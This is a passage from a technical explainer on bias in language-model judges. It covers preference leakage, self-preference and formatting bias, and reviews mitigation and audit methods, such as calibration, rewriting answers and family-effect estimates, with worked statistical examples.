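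This gap is too small to show that Flash is the better judge. It amounts to six comparisons out of 400, and the 95% confidence intervals largely overlap (67 to 76% for Flash and 65 to 74% for Claude). A paired test would be more sensitive because both judges saw the same pairs, but six extra correct verdicts would be significant only if there were fewer than ten pairs on which only one judge was right. Two different judges would almost certainly exceed ten, since changing the prompt for a single judge produced at least 35 such pairs in every comparison Soumik reports.

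Flash also scored highest among many combinations of judge and method, so its score is probably partly luck. Paying 15 times as much brought no measurable improvement on this test, but Claude could still be a few points better.

More surprisingly, Gemini Flash beat the more expensive Gemini model by 5.5 points, or 22 comparisons, when both used the combined method. The gap may well be more than chance, but Soumik did not test differences between judges. Flash's improvement over the simple prompt probably came partly from calling more ties. It called 4% of the comparisons ties with the simple prompt and 16% with the combined method, while human annotators called 24% ties.

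The ranking changed on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. Claude did best, at 87.0% with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 83.0% for Flash. With only about 200 questions, this difference could also be due to chance.

Both Gemini models strongly favoured formatted text. When shown the same content as plain prose and with headings, lists and bold type, Pro chose the formatted version more often by 76 percentage points and Flash by 72. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. The models' preference could contribute to leakage, since students can inherit their generator's formatting. It was no weaker in Pro, the more expensive model.

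### When is a larger judge worth the money?

The answer depends on whether the smaller judge's errors are random. Suppose people would prefer a student model's answer to a rival's on 55% of questions. A judge that is right 90% of the time and otherwise errs at random would prefer the student on 54%, and one that is right 70% of the time would prefer it on 52%. Both judges rank the student first, but its margin above 50% shrinks from 5 points to 4 with the stronger judge and to 2 with the weaker one. The weaker judge therefore needs about four times as many questions as the stronger one to detect the student's lead as reliably.

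In that example, the more accurate judge is worth up to four times the price per question. If it costs 15 times as much, a developer with plenty of questions would do better to use the cheaper judge on more of them. But a judge that is right only 54% of the time would produce a score of 50.4% and need a hundred times as many questions as the 90% judge, so a low price doesn't help if the judge's accuracy is too low.

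Suppose a large judge is related to the rival's generator and shifts the result by 10 points. The result would be 45%, which puts the wrong model first, no matter how many questions the developer used. For a close contest on an open-ended task, a smaller independent judge is therefore usually the better choice, if it can do the task. Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy, so the developer should still check the smaller judge against some human labels.

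A larger judge is worth paying for when the task is too hard for a smaller one, since a judge that can't follow a proof may repeatedly prefer a wrong answer that sounds more confident. Leakage was higher in writing than in mathematics, so if the only capable judge is related to a contestant, using it is probably less risky in mathematics. A mid-sized judge is also more likely to be good enough for writing, so there is less reason to accept a related judge there just because it is larger.

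## Can the bias be reduced without changing the judge?

A developer sometimes has to keep a related judge because no other model can do the task or a leaderboard requires it. The developer can still change the judge's instructions, the answers it reads or the verdicts it returns, or retrain the judge if its weights are open. In the one direct comparison of such methods, only a correction fitted to similar cases made a large difference. Retraining has reduced related biases, but nobody seems to have tested it on preference leakage.

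### Error Bias

The preference leakage score (PLS) shows only how far two judges disagree, so Li and colleagues compared the methods by Error Bias, which uses human labels. Call the model that the judge might favour the target. Then

$$
\text{Error Bias}=\frac{N(\text{judge picks target, people prefer other})}{N(\text{people prefer other})}-\frac{N(\text{judge picks other, people prefer target})}{N(\text{people prefer target})}
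$$

Suppose people compare 200 pairs of answers, preferring the target's answer in 80 and the other answer in 120. The judge wrongly picks the target in 36 of the 120 (30%) and wrongly picks the other answer in 8 of the 80 (10%), so its Error Bias is 30 − 10 = 20 points. It gives the target 72 + 36 = 108 wins, a win rate of 54%, compared with 40% from people.

If people give the target a win rate of $w$, and the two error rates in the formula are $f$ and $m$, the judge inflates the win rate by $(1-w)f-wm$. When people are evenly split, this is half the Error Bias.

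A judge can have a low Error Bias and still be inaccurate. One that decides by coin toss is wrong half the time in both directions, so it scores zero. A method could therefore lower the score by making the judge less accurate, and Li and colleagues don't report accuracy alongside Error Bias.

A high Error Bias can also come from a fair judge. Suppose the target's answers really are better in 80% of pairs, and 10% of the human labels are mistakes. Few labels favour the other answer, so mistakes make up a large share of them. A perfect judge would disagree with 31% of the labels favouring the other answer but only 3% of those favouring the target, giving it an Error Bias of 28 points. The score is hard to interpret without an unrelated judge's score on the same pairs, which Li and colleagues don't report. Differences between methods are more informative, because the pairs stay the same.

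### Which answers did the judge compare?

Li and colleagues took their pairs from three public collections of human judgments: PPE, MT-Bench and a set of Chatbot Arena votes. GPT-4 was the target model. They don't name the judge model, but one of the methods involved warning the judge against self-preference, so it was presumably GPT-4 as well.

The paper's main text and appendix describe the pairs differently. According to the main text, one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. Overrating those answers would be preference leakage. According to the appendix, one answer came from GPT-4 itself and the other from its student. In that case, the judge's bias towards the target would be self-preference, and any leakage would favour the student and work against that bias.

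The appendix also describes a correction that compares the judge's probability of choosing "the target" with its probability of choosing "the student". This fits the second account. If that account is right, the results mainly concern self-preference, and it's uncertain how far they apply to leakage.

| Method | Error Bias |
|---|---|
| No mitigation | 17.8 |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
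| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One global correction (auto-calibration) | 20.7 |
| Context-dependent correction (contextual calibration) | 7.3 |

The researchers call these results preliminary and report neither the number of pairs nor margins of error. If there were 300 pairs on each side and the judge's error rates were 30% and 12%, the margin of error would be about 6 points. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise because they reuse the same pairs, but a change of half a point or one point still can't be distinguished from noise, and only the context-dependent correction has a clearly larger effect.

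### Warnings and reasoning

The judge was warned not to favour itself and told to consider only content and relevance. This might fail because, in the recognition tests, judges couldn't reliably identify which answers came from their students, so they would have little basis for choosing which verdicts to correct.

Asking a judge to review its own verdicts can make it less accurate and more biased. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, asked three open judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters to review their verdicts and correct any bias. Accuracy fell for all three on all five benchmarks. On the Natural Questions dataset, the share of cases in which Llama 3.1 preferred its own wrong answer to another model's right one rose from 7.0% to 40.5% after the review. Larger judges may handle such a request better.

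Step-by-step reasoning has more support, though its effect on Error Bias was small. In Soumik's formatting test, it reduced the preference for formatted text from 76 to 60 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 68 to 49 for Claude Sonnet 4. It also raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 65.2%.

More accurate judging isn't always less biased, however. Soumik's combined method adds a rubric and judges each pair in both orders. With it, Claude's agreement with people was higher still, but its preference for formatting was 73 points, slightly stronger than with the simple prompt. Judging in both orders on its own hardly affected any model's preference for formatting. No method reduced the preference for longer answers in all the models. A developer who checks only agreement with human labels could therefore adopt a prompt that leaves a bias in place or makes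 it worse.

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference in four models with a prompt that makes the judge choose a winner on each of five criteria and takes the majority as the verdict. When a judge scores an answer as a whole, one familiar feature, such as its layout, can raise the scores for accuracy, depth and clarity together. Choosing a winner on each criterion should limit this, but the prompt won't help if the same feature sways three of the five choices. Yang and colleagues tested it on judges' own answers, not on student models' answers.

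### How the two corrections work

Both corrections leave the judge as it is and adjust its verdicts afterwards. They use the probabilities that the judge assigns to its two possible choices, so they work only if the developer can obtain those probabilities. Li and colleagues describe the corrections in words. In a simple version, the judge's lean towards the target is

$$
\ell=\log\frac{P(\text{judge picks target})}{P(\text{judge picks other})}
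$$

and the global correction has three steps.

1. Run the judge on a held-out calibration set, meaning pairs that play no part in the final test.
2. Estimate a single number $b$ for how far the judge leans too much towards the target.
3. For each new pair, compute $\ell-b$ and choose the target only if the result is above zero.

The correction overturns only verdicts that were fairly close. Suppose $b=0.6$. If the judge gives the target a 60% probability, then $\ell=0.41$ and the corrected value is -0.19, so the verdict changes. At 80%, $\ell=1.39$ and the corrected value is 0.79, so the verdict stands.

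The context-dependent correction estimates a separate $b$ for each kind of case. If the judge's excess lean is 0.9 in writing and 0.1 in mathematics, a 60% verdict for the target is reversed in writing but stands in mathematics. One average value would correct too little in writing and too much in mathematics. Li and colleagues found more leakage in writing than in mathematics, so separate values make sense. They don't specify how they decided which cases were similar, which makes the method hard to reproduce.

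Error Bias rose from 17.8 without correction to 20.7 with the global correction, and varying bias can't fully explain the rise. Subtracting a positive $b$ can only turn verdicts for the target into verdicts for the other answer. This reduces the first error rate in the formula and raises the second, so Error Bias can't go up. The rise therefore suggests that $b$ had the wrong sign and pushed verdicts towards the target, unless the judge's underlying verdicts changed between runs. The sign could be wrong if the judge leaned differently on the calibration pairs than on the test pairs.

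Setting $b$ properly requires human labels, because a judge's lean reflects quality as well as bias. If the judge favours the target in 65% of writing pairs, the target may write better, and only human labels can show how much of the lean is excessive. The labels have to come from similar cases, since a value estimated on mathematics is a poor guide to writing. The correction also has to be tested on held-out labels, because it will look better than it is on the pairs used to fit it.

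The context-dependent correction therefore needs many human labels. Suppose people preferred the unrelated model's answer in 50 labelled writing pairs, and the judge got 30% of them wrong. The margin of error on that rate is about 13 percentage points either way. A developer with ten kinds of question would need hundreds or thousands of labels, and probably new ones after replacing the judge or the generator. If only the overall win rate matters, the same labels can be used to correct it without adjusting individual verdicts.

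### Can rewriting the answers help?

In one experiment, Qwen-3-8B rewrote the students' answers to remove one surface feature at a time, such as style (features like tone and sentence rhythm) or wording (the choice of words and phrases). The PLS for GPT and Gemini nearly halved, but paraphrasing did not reduce Error Bias.

| Answers shown to the judges | GPT and Gemini | GPT and LLaMA | LLaMA and Gemini |
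|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

The table doesn't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that GPT judges respond more to style and LLaMA judges more to format. Removing style and removing format had almost the same effect for LLaMA and Gemini, and a PLS is calculated for a pair of judges, so it can't show which of them responded. Gemini's preference for formatted text might explain much of the effect of removing format. In Soumik's tests, the two Gemini models had the strongest preference for formatted text and GPT-4o had only a slight one (10 points), but those were newer Gemini versions.

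For GPT and Gemini, all three rewrites lowered the PLS by similar amounts. Each removed feature may have mattered about equally, or any rewrite by Qwen may make the two students sound more alike. The researchers didn't run a control in which Qwen rewrote the answers without removing any particular feature, which would have helped distinguish these explanations. They also didn't try removing all three features together.

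The good rewriting results are compatible with the poor paraphrasing result because the two experiments differ in almost every respect. The rewriting experiment used students trained for the purpose and pairs of judges that included Gemini 2.0. The paraphrasing experiment used GPT-4 as the target and older public models. The rewriting also targeted specific features, while the paper describes the paraphrasing only in general terms, as applied to prompts or answers.

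A lower preference leakage score (PLS) is not enough to show that rewriting made either judge more accurate. Suppose people would give a student model 45% of the wins, the judge that generated its training data gives it 58%, and a second judge gives it 40%. After rewriting, the two judges give it 57% and 48%. The gap between them has halved, from 18 points to 9, but the first judge's error has fallen only from 13 points to 12. Most of the change came from the second judge, whose figure rose past the human one.

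Error Bias also compares verdicts on rewritten text with human labels for the original text. If people preferred an answer for its clear layout and the rewrite removed that layout, a judge could assess the rewritten pair correctly and still be marked wrong.

Rewriting can remove style that makes an answer better. Headings can make long instructions easier to follow, and style is much of the quality of a poem or a letter of condolence. A rewriting model may also fix a weak student's clumsy sentences or introduce mistakes into a good answer, and either would narrow a real difference between the models. The final score then describes the rewritten text, which no user will see.

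The rewriter also adds its own style. In a pairwise comparison it does this to both answers, so much of the effect should cancel. But if the rewriter is Qwen, the answer from a student trained on Qwen's text would probably change less than its rival's. Some of the original style may also remain, since rephrased text can still reveal its source model.

Soumik recommends putting all answers in the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore format. The first option doesn't need a language model, because a short program can strip headings and bold type without changing any words. That makes it the safest form of rewriting when layout isn't part of the task. Stripping the formatting won't remove sentence rhythm or tone, so some leakage will probably remain.

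### Cleaning the verdicts that train a judge

Many developers train small open models to imitate the verdicts of a stronger "teacher" model, because the small judges are cheaper to run. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that such a judge also learns to favour answers written by its teacher. This resembles preference leakage by inheritance, except that here the judge is the trained model and the teacher writes the answers.

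Researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on GPT-4's verdicts and written feedback for about 3,400 pairs of answers, and tested it on a filtered version of the OffsetBias benchmark. Every test pair contained a deliberately flawed answer written by GPT-4 and a better one written by another model. Guessing would be right half the time, but the original Mistral was right 32.2% of the time, a version trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts 26.9%, and the version trained on GPT-4's verdicts 18.2%. All three judges usually chose the flawed answer, presumably in part because those answers were fluent, and training on GPT-4's verdicts made this worse.

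The written feedback carries some of the bias. When Liu and colleagues kept only the examples where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked the same winner, the judge trained on GPT-4's feedback still did worse, at 18.0% against 23.0%. With matching labels, the gap shrank on this training set but grew slightly on a second one, so the researchers' claim that it shrinks is true only for the first.

Their remedy, AGDe-Judge, brings in an assistant, a second model with no known bias towards the teacher. It has three stages.

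1. **Filter the labels.** The assistant judges the same pairs as the teacher. A copy of Llama 2 trains on 1,000 pairs where the two agree, using direct preference optimization. The method then checks every pair against this model and drops those where the teacher's preferred answer has no clear lead.
2. **Rewrite the feedback.** The assistant lists serious flaws in both answers and revises the teacher's feedback to take them into account.
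3. **Train the judge** on the remaining labels and the revised feedback.

The lead in the first stage is a reward margin. Write $y^{+}$ for the answer that the teacher preferred, $y^{-}$ for the one it rejected, $M$ for the trained copy of Llama 2 and $M_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model without that training. The margin is

$$
t=\log\frac{M(y^{+}\mid x)}{M_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{M(y^{-}\mid x)}{M_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}
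$$

The margin is large when training on the agreed verdicts made the preferred answer much more probable relative to the rejected one. The main experiments kept pairs with a margin above 5.

Accuracy on OffsetBias rose from 18.2% to 39.1% with GPT-3.5 as the assistant, and to 37.3% with Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks rose from 74.4% to 77.1% with either assistant. Filtering the labels alone raised OffsetBias accuracy to 27.4% and revising the feedback alone raised it to 33.5%, so most of the improvement came from revising the feedback.

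Simpler methods came close to AGDe-Judge. A judge trained only on Qwen's verdicts reached 36.0% on OffsetBias, almost as good as AGDe-Judge with Qwen as the assistant, but it averaged lower on the ordinary benchmarks, at 75.0%. Averaging the weights of a judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts and one trained on Qwen's gave 34.0% on OffsetBias and 76.8% on the ordinary benchmarks. AGDe-Judge is also sensitive to its threshold. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, a minimum margin of 0 gave 27.7% and a margin of 10 gave 23.9%, so a developer who chose a poor threshold would lose most of the benefit.

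Liu and colleagues used only GPT-4 as the teacher and didn't test students trained on GPT-4's answers. A judge that has learned to favour GPT-4's style would plausibly favour those students too, and cleaner training data might then help, but this is a guess. Even the best version of their judge chose the flawed GPT-4 answer in about 61% of pairs.

### Training judges towards a group consensus

The team that tested second looks, Liu and colleagues, proposed another way of retraining judges, called Genii (Group-Based Polling Optimization). It uses no human labels. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B took turns answering 7,992 prompts, five times each. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measured how similar each answer was to the other models' answers. For an answer $y$ from model $i$ in a group of $m$ models, the consistency score is

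$$
S(y)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos\bigl(\mathrm{Emb}(y),\,\mathrm{Emb}(y_j)\bigr)
$$

where $y_j$ is the answer of model $j$. For each prompt, the researchers took the answers with the highest and lowest scores and trained all three models to prefer the first. Genii therefore trains the models to answer questions as the group does, and any improvement in their judging is indirect.

The researchers tested each judge for harmful self-preference (preferring its own wrong answer to a right one) on three sets of factual questions, and for accuracy on five judging benchmarks. These are the averages.

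| Judge | Harmful self-preference, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 2.6% | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39.8% | 34.7% | 60.5% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.5% | 50.6% | 63.6% | 66.7% |

In a second group, made up of three sizes of Qwen2.5, the 14-billion-parameter model's harmful self-preference on TriviaQA rose from 21.4% to 31.1%, and the 3-billion-parameter model became less accurate on two benchmarks. These results are exceptions to the paper's claim that every model in the group improved on every dataset.

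The drop in self-preference may also be partly an artefact of the test. The answers counted as the judges' own came from the original models, while the judges were the retrained ones. If training changed how Qwen writes, the old answers would no longer be in its style, and it might favour them less for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues found that the retrained models assigned lower probability to their old wrong answers. They present this as a sign of reduced bias, but it would also happen if the models' style had changed. A fairer test would have each retrained judge compare its own new answers with other models' answers.

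One of their ablations makes this concern more serious for Qwen. When the researchers trained on randomly chosen pairs of answers, without using the consistency scores, Qwen's harmful self-preference on Natural Questions still fell from 63.5% to 53.8%, almost as far as the 52.1% it reached with Genii. For Gemma, random pairs made self-preference worse, so the choice of answers matters for some models.

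Similarity to a group is also an imperfect guide to quality, since an answer based on a misconception the group shares would score well. In 200 test cases, the highest-scoring answer matched the human choice a little over 60% of the time, which is far better than picking at random but still often wrong.

Genii was not tested on students trained on a judge's answers, and it could create new relations of the kind that cause leakage. Each judge trains on text written by the others, so by Li and colleagues' definition it becomes related to all of them by inheritance. A Qwen judge that was independent of a Llama-trained student would no longer be independent after this training. The retrained judges' verdicts also became more alike, which the paper presents as a benefit, but a panel of these judges would lose some of the variety that makes a panel useful.

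## How can a judge be tested for bias before its scores are used?

To test a judge for preference leakage, a developer has to estimate how many points the judge adds to a student's score because it is related to the student's generator, and then check whether those points could change a decision. A general accuracy test won't show this bias, because a judge can agree with people on most questions and still make nearly all its mistakes in one student's favour.

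An audit has five steps.

1. Record the lineage of the generator, the student and the judge. For each one, note the exact version, the model it descends from and any model that wrote or selected its training data. Where the developer hasn't disclosed this, write "unknown".
2. Have judges from several families score the same answers, with each pair shown in both orders. At least one judge should have no known relation to any of the generators.
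3. Have people label a random sample of the same pairs without seeing the models' names or the judges' verdicts.
4. Estimate the bias, with an interval that shows how uncertain the estimate is.
5. Compare the bias with the score gap that has to be decided. A bias of 3 points matters if two models are 2 points apart, but probably not if they are 20 points apart.

The estimate is the hardest part, because a judge that gives a student high scores may simply be right about it.

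### Separating bias from quality

Awuni and colleagues showed that checking whether a judge scores its own family's models above other models mostly measures how good the family is. They had one judge from each of four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare the families' answers to 194 prompts. Each judge saw all six pairs of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments.

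Let $P(j,c)$ be the average share of a comparison that judge $j$ awards to candidate family $c$, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. If a judge picks different winners in the two orders, each answer gets 0.5. Every comparison shares out one point, so a judge's four averages always add up to 2. Each average can be split into three parts:

$$
P(j,c)=0.5+b_c+u_{jc}
$$

Here $b_c$ is the candidate's average score from all four judges minus 0.5, used as a measure of the candidate's quality. The term $u_{jc}$ is the extra support that judge $j$ gives candidate $c$. By definition, the values of $u$ sum to zero for each judge and for each candidate.

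The obvious test compares a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its support for the other three. In a table with one row per judge, it stays within a single row:

$$
R_f=P(f,f)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{c\neq f}P(f,c)
$$

Since the row adds up to 2, the other three entries add up to $2-P(f,f)$, and

$$
R_f=\frac{4}{3}\bigl(P(f,f)-0.5\bigr)=\frac{4}{3}\,(b_f+u_{ff})
$$

The row estimate therefore contains the family's quality, $b_f$, as well as the judge's bias. To remove the quality term, Awuni and colleagues kept the candidate fixed and changed the judge, which means comparing entries within a column:

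$$
C_f=P(f,f)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)
$$

The other three judges give the family $0.5+b_f-u_{ff}/3$ on average, because the values of $u$ in a column add up to zero. Subtracting this from $P(f,f)$ cancels $b_f$ and leaves

$$
C_f=\frac{4}{3}\,u_{ff}
$$

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other three families an average of 0.460, so the row estimate is 0.160. But the other judges also scored Qwen's answers highly, at 0.544 on average. The column estimate is therefore 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076, less than half as large. The remaining 0.084 of the row estimate arises because Qwen's answers did well with the whole panel.

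| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Row estimate | Column estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.102) |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 (0.056 to 0.111) |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 (0.007 to 0.060) |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | -0.004 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.103) |

The row estimate makes the opposite mistake with the Yi judge, which looks fair because it split its points almost evenly between Yi and the rest. The other judges scored Yi's answers clearly below average, so the even split reflects the Yi judge's bias toward Yi. Across the four families, the row estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with a standard rating of the candidates' strength.

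The column estimate has a weakness of its own, which is that it measures a judge against other judges that may also be biased. When the Qwen judge lifts Qwen, it takes those points from the other three families, and this makes their own judges look more generous by comparison. If each judge takes its lift evenly from the other families, and $d_f$ is the lift compared with a neutral judge, then

$$
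C_f=d_f+\frac{1}{9}\sum_{j\neq f}d_j
$$

Solving this for the four families gives lifts of about 6.9 points for Gemma, 6.0 each for Qwen and Yi, and 1.3 for Llama, so the evidence that the Llama judge favours its own family is weaker than its column estimate suggests.

### How solid is the family effect?

The average family effect of 6.7 percentage points has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. When Awuni and colleagues reran the smaller judges at full numerical precision, the effect was 6.6 points. They also ran the analysis in 72 variations, changing the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges. The effect was positive every time but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is much better established than its size.

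One of their robustness checks reintroduces the quality problem. They removed Qwen as a judge but kept its answers in the contest, so the own-family figures came only from the three weaker families, while the comparison figures still included Qwen's strong answers. This made the overall effect appear to fall from 6.7 to 3.7 points. The mean of the three remaining column estimates is 6.5 points, so removing the Qwen judge made almost no difference.

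Human-judged quality doesn't explain the effect either. Three researchers labelled 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the answers. Awuni and colleagues dropped one researcher for failing preset quality criteria, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. On the 248 pairs that could be matched to verdicts from all four judges, the coefficient for a shared family was 0.370 without the human labels and 0.382 with them. If own-family judges had simply recognised better answers, the coefficient should have fallen. However, the two researchers agreed only moderately, and labels this noisy can't rule out small differences in quality.

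A judge was more familiar with its own family's text, giving each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' text. That gap statistically accounts for most of the family effect, whereas a measure of how similar the answers were in general style and meaning didn't predict the verdicts. These probabilities are easy to record if the judge's weights are open. A large gap between related and unrelated models would be a reason to collect more human labels, but it wouldn't measure bias.

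These results concern family preference, so the 6.7 points can't serve as an estimate of preference leakage, though the method is easier to apply to leakage than the number is.

### Why show each pair in both orders?

The judges in this panel reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs overall when the two answers swapped places. The reversal rate ranged from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma.

Some reversals are just noise. Suppose a judge has a consistent opinion about which answer is better but picks that answer only with probability $p$ each time. Its two verdicts will differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. A higher rate means that the order itself influences the judge. If a judge ignored the answers and picked whichever came first with probability $q$, its two verdicts would name different answers with probability

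$$
q^2+(1-q)^2
$$

Gemma's rate of 78.8% corresponds to $q\approx0.88$. A developer who showed Gemma each pair once would mostly be measuring which answer came first. This probably also explains why using Gemma alone changed 58.3% of outcomes compared with the balanced panel, while using Qwen alone changed 22.1%.

Splitting the point when a judge gives different verdicts in the two answer orders removes the advantage of coming first, but it also hides any family preference on those pairs. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs on which a judge was consistent, the family effect rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points. The increase shows that an unstable judge can look less biased than it is, but the higher figure isn't a better estimate, because consistent pairs differ from the rest and far more of them came from Qwen than from Gemma.

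Other judges are much less affected by the order of the answers. Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Checking for position bias is still worthwhile because it identifies unusable judges early, as does checking how often a judge declares a tie. Awuni and colleagues had planned to include Falcon 40B, but it called 88.5% of comparisons a tie, and they excluded it under a rule they had set before calculating any family effect.

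### Collecting human labels

Comparing judges with one another can't reveal an error they all share, so the audit needs people as well. Annotators shouldn't see the judge's verdict before they label, because that would make a biased judge look accurate. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes an experiment in which a model's suggestions shifted crowdworkers' labels towards the model's. When researchers then tested the model against those labels, its measured performance rose.

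A fixed budget can pay for many questions with a few annotators each, or fewer questions with more annotators. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that, in simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, capturing the full range of opinion generally took more than ten annotators per example. Comparisons with a majority vote worked better with more examples and only a few annotators each. An audit of a win rate is closer to the majority-vote case, so extra money should usually go to more questions.

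The labelled set also needs enough bad answers. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are good, and a judge accepts all of them along with 8 of the 10 bad ones. It agrees with people 92% of the time but misses most of the errors. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.31. Strong models can have this problem too. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project page from a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that a model's high rating in head-to-head contests does not predict how well it validates other models' answers.

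### Google's guidance

Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes a three-part method for auditing judges that Google set out in October.

- **Internal stability.** The judge scores the same output several times. If its scores vary widely, the scoring instructions may be too vague.
- **Human agreement.** Developers compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance.
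- **Several judges.** Separate evaluators score separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone, so that good formatting can't raise every score at once. At least two different models also score each output, and developers look for divergence between them.

These are sensible checks for a judge in general, but a judge with strong preference leakage could pass all three. A biased judge can be perfectly repeatable, and a second model may share its preferences. The agreement test can miss leakage too, because kappa doesn't depend only on what matters here, the direction of the errors. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, part of Google's documentation for web developers, recommends a kappa of at least 0.61. Suppose people compare 200 pairs and prefer the student in exactly half of them. Two judges each disagree with people on 38 pairs:

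| Judge | Errors for the student | Errors against the student | Kappa | Student's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced errors | 19 | 19 | 0.62 | 50% |
| One-sided errors | 38 | 0 | 0.62 | 69% |

Both judges meet the target, but one inflates the student's win rate by 19 points. Developers therefore also need to calculate Error Bias for both related and unrelated students.

The suggested test sets can also be too small to detect bias. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* gives an example of a set with 10 passing and 20 failing answers. That may be enough to find a badly written rubric. But if the judge wrongly passes 30% of the failing answers, the margin of error on that rate is about 20 percentage points either way, which would hide most of the biases measured so far.

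Developers don't have to build all of these tests themselves. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) released a tool through RAND, an American research institute, in response to problems such as prompt sensitivity and self-preference.

### A regression that uses human scores

When judges give scores instead of picking winners, human scores can go directly into the estimate. The regression of Spiliopoulou and colleagues does this:

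$$
\tilde S_{idmj}=\alpha+\delta_j+\beta_j S_{idm}+\gamma_j\,\mathbf 1[m=j]+\lambda_{F(j)}\,\mathbf 1[F(m)=F(j),\,m\neq j]+\eta_d+\varepsilon_{idmj}
$$

The left side is the score from judge $j$ for model $m$'s answer to prompt $i$ on quality dimension $d$, such as completeness. A bold 1 equals one when the condition in its brackets holds and zero otherwise. The terms on the right have these meanings:

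- $\alpha$ is a common starting level, and $\delta_j$ is how lenient or strict this judge is towards everyone.
- $S_{idm}$ is the human score for the same answer, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly the judge's score rises with it.
- $\gamma_j$ is the extra credit that the judge gives its own answers, which is its self-preference.
- $\lambda_{F(j)}$ is the extra credit for other models in the judge's family, $F(j)$.
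- $\eta_d$ allows for dimensions on which judges score higher or lower than people in general.
- $\varepsilon_{idmj}$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

In the paper's simulated example, $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.25$, and the other terms are zero. If people score two answers at 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40. If people instead score the judge's own answer at 0.30 and the other at 0.60, the judge gives them 0.49 and 0.48. These raw scores look fair, and only a comparison with the human scores reveals that the judge has added 0.25 to its own answer.

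The real data came from nine Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral models that answered 596 prompts. Three trained annotators scored each of the 5,364 answers on six dimensions, and their average served as the human score. The regression showed that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own, mainly on faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from their own model families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Most judges showed more self-preference on open questions than on summarisation, although the two groups of prompts also differed in age.

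The biases were small in absolute terms, but the gaps between models were also small, with most average scores between 0.90 and 1.0. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that a difference of 0.02, comparable to the self-preference they measured, could matter when comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o.

The method depends heavily on the human scores. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but a chance-corrected measure of their agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, averaged only 0.28. Part of the reason is that most answers got high scores, which makes alpha a harsh measure. Noise in the human scores can still create the appearance of bias. Let $r$ be the share of the variation in human scores that reflects real quality, and let $\Delta$ be how much better the judge's own answers really are. With the usual assumptions about random measurement error, the regression gives

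$$
\hat\gamma\approx\gamma+\beta(1-r)\Delta
$$

If $\beta=0.8$, $r=0.6$ and $\Delta=0.05$, an unbiased judge would appear to favour itself by 0.016, which is close to the 0.02 that could matter in practice. More annotators per answer would raise $r$ and shrink this error. When the audit uses fine-grained scores, that is one reason to spend some of the budget on annotators rather than all of it on extra questions.

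The regression also assumes that people and the judge have the same general preferences, for example about length. In this dataset, controlling for length hardly changed the results. The researchers also replaced the human scores with scores from models in a family they had left out of the comparison, and the results were again similar. This helps when human labels are scarce, but it can't detect a preference that the substitute models share with the judge being tested.

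### Adapting the tests to preference leakage

None of these methods was designed for students trained on a judge's answers, but all three can be adapted.

Li and colleagues' main experiment has the cleanest design, in which the students share a base model and every generator judges every pair. The column estimate compares the support a student gets from its own generator with the support it gets from the other judges. Comparing within a column removes differences caused by one generator being a better teacher. The estimate gives a separate figure for each judge, whereas the preference leakage score describes two judges together.

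The table illustrates this with the human-labelled data for the three Mistral students. Each student had two opponents, so its share of wins is an average over two contests. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Judge | Share of wins it gave its own student | Row estimate | Column estimate | Error compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 19.7 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
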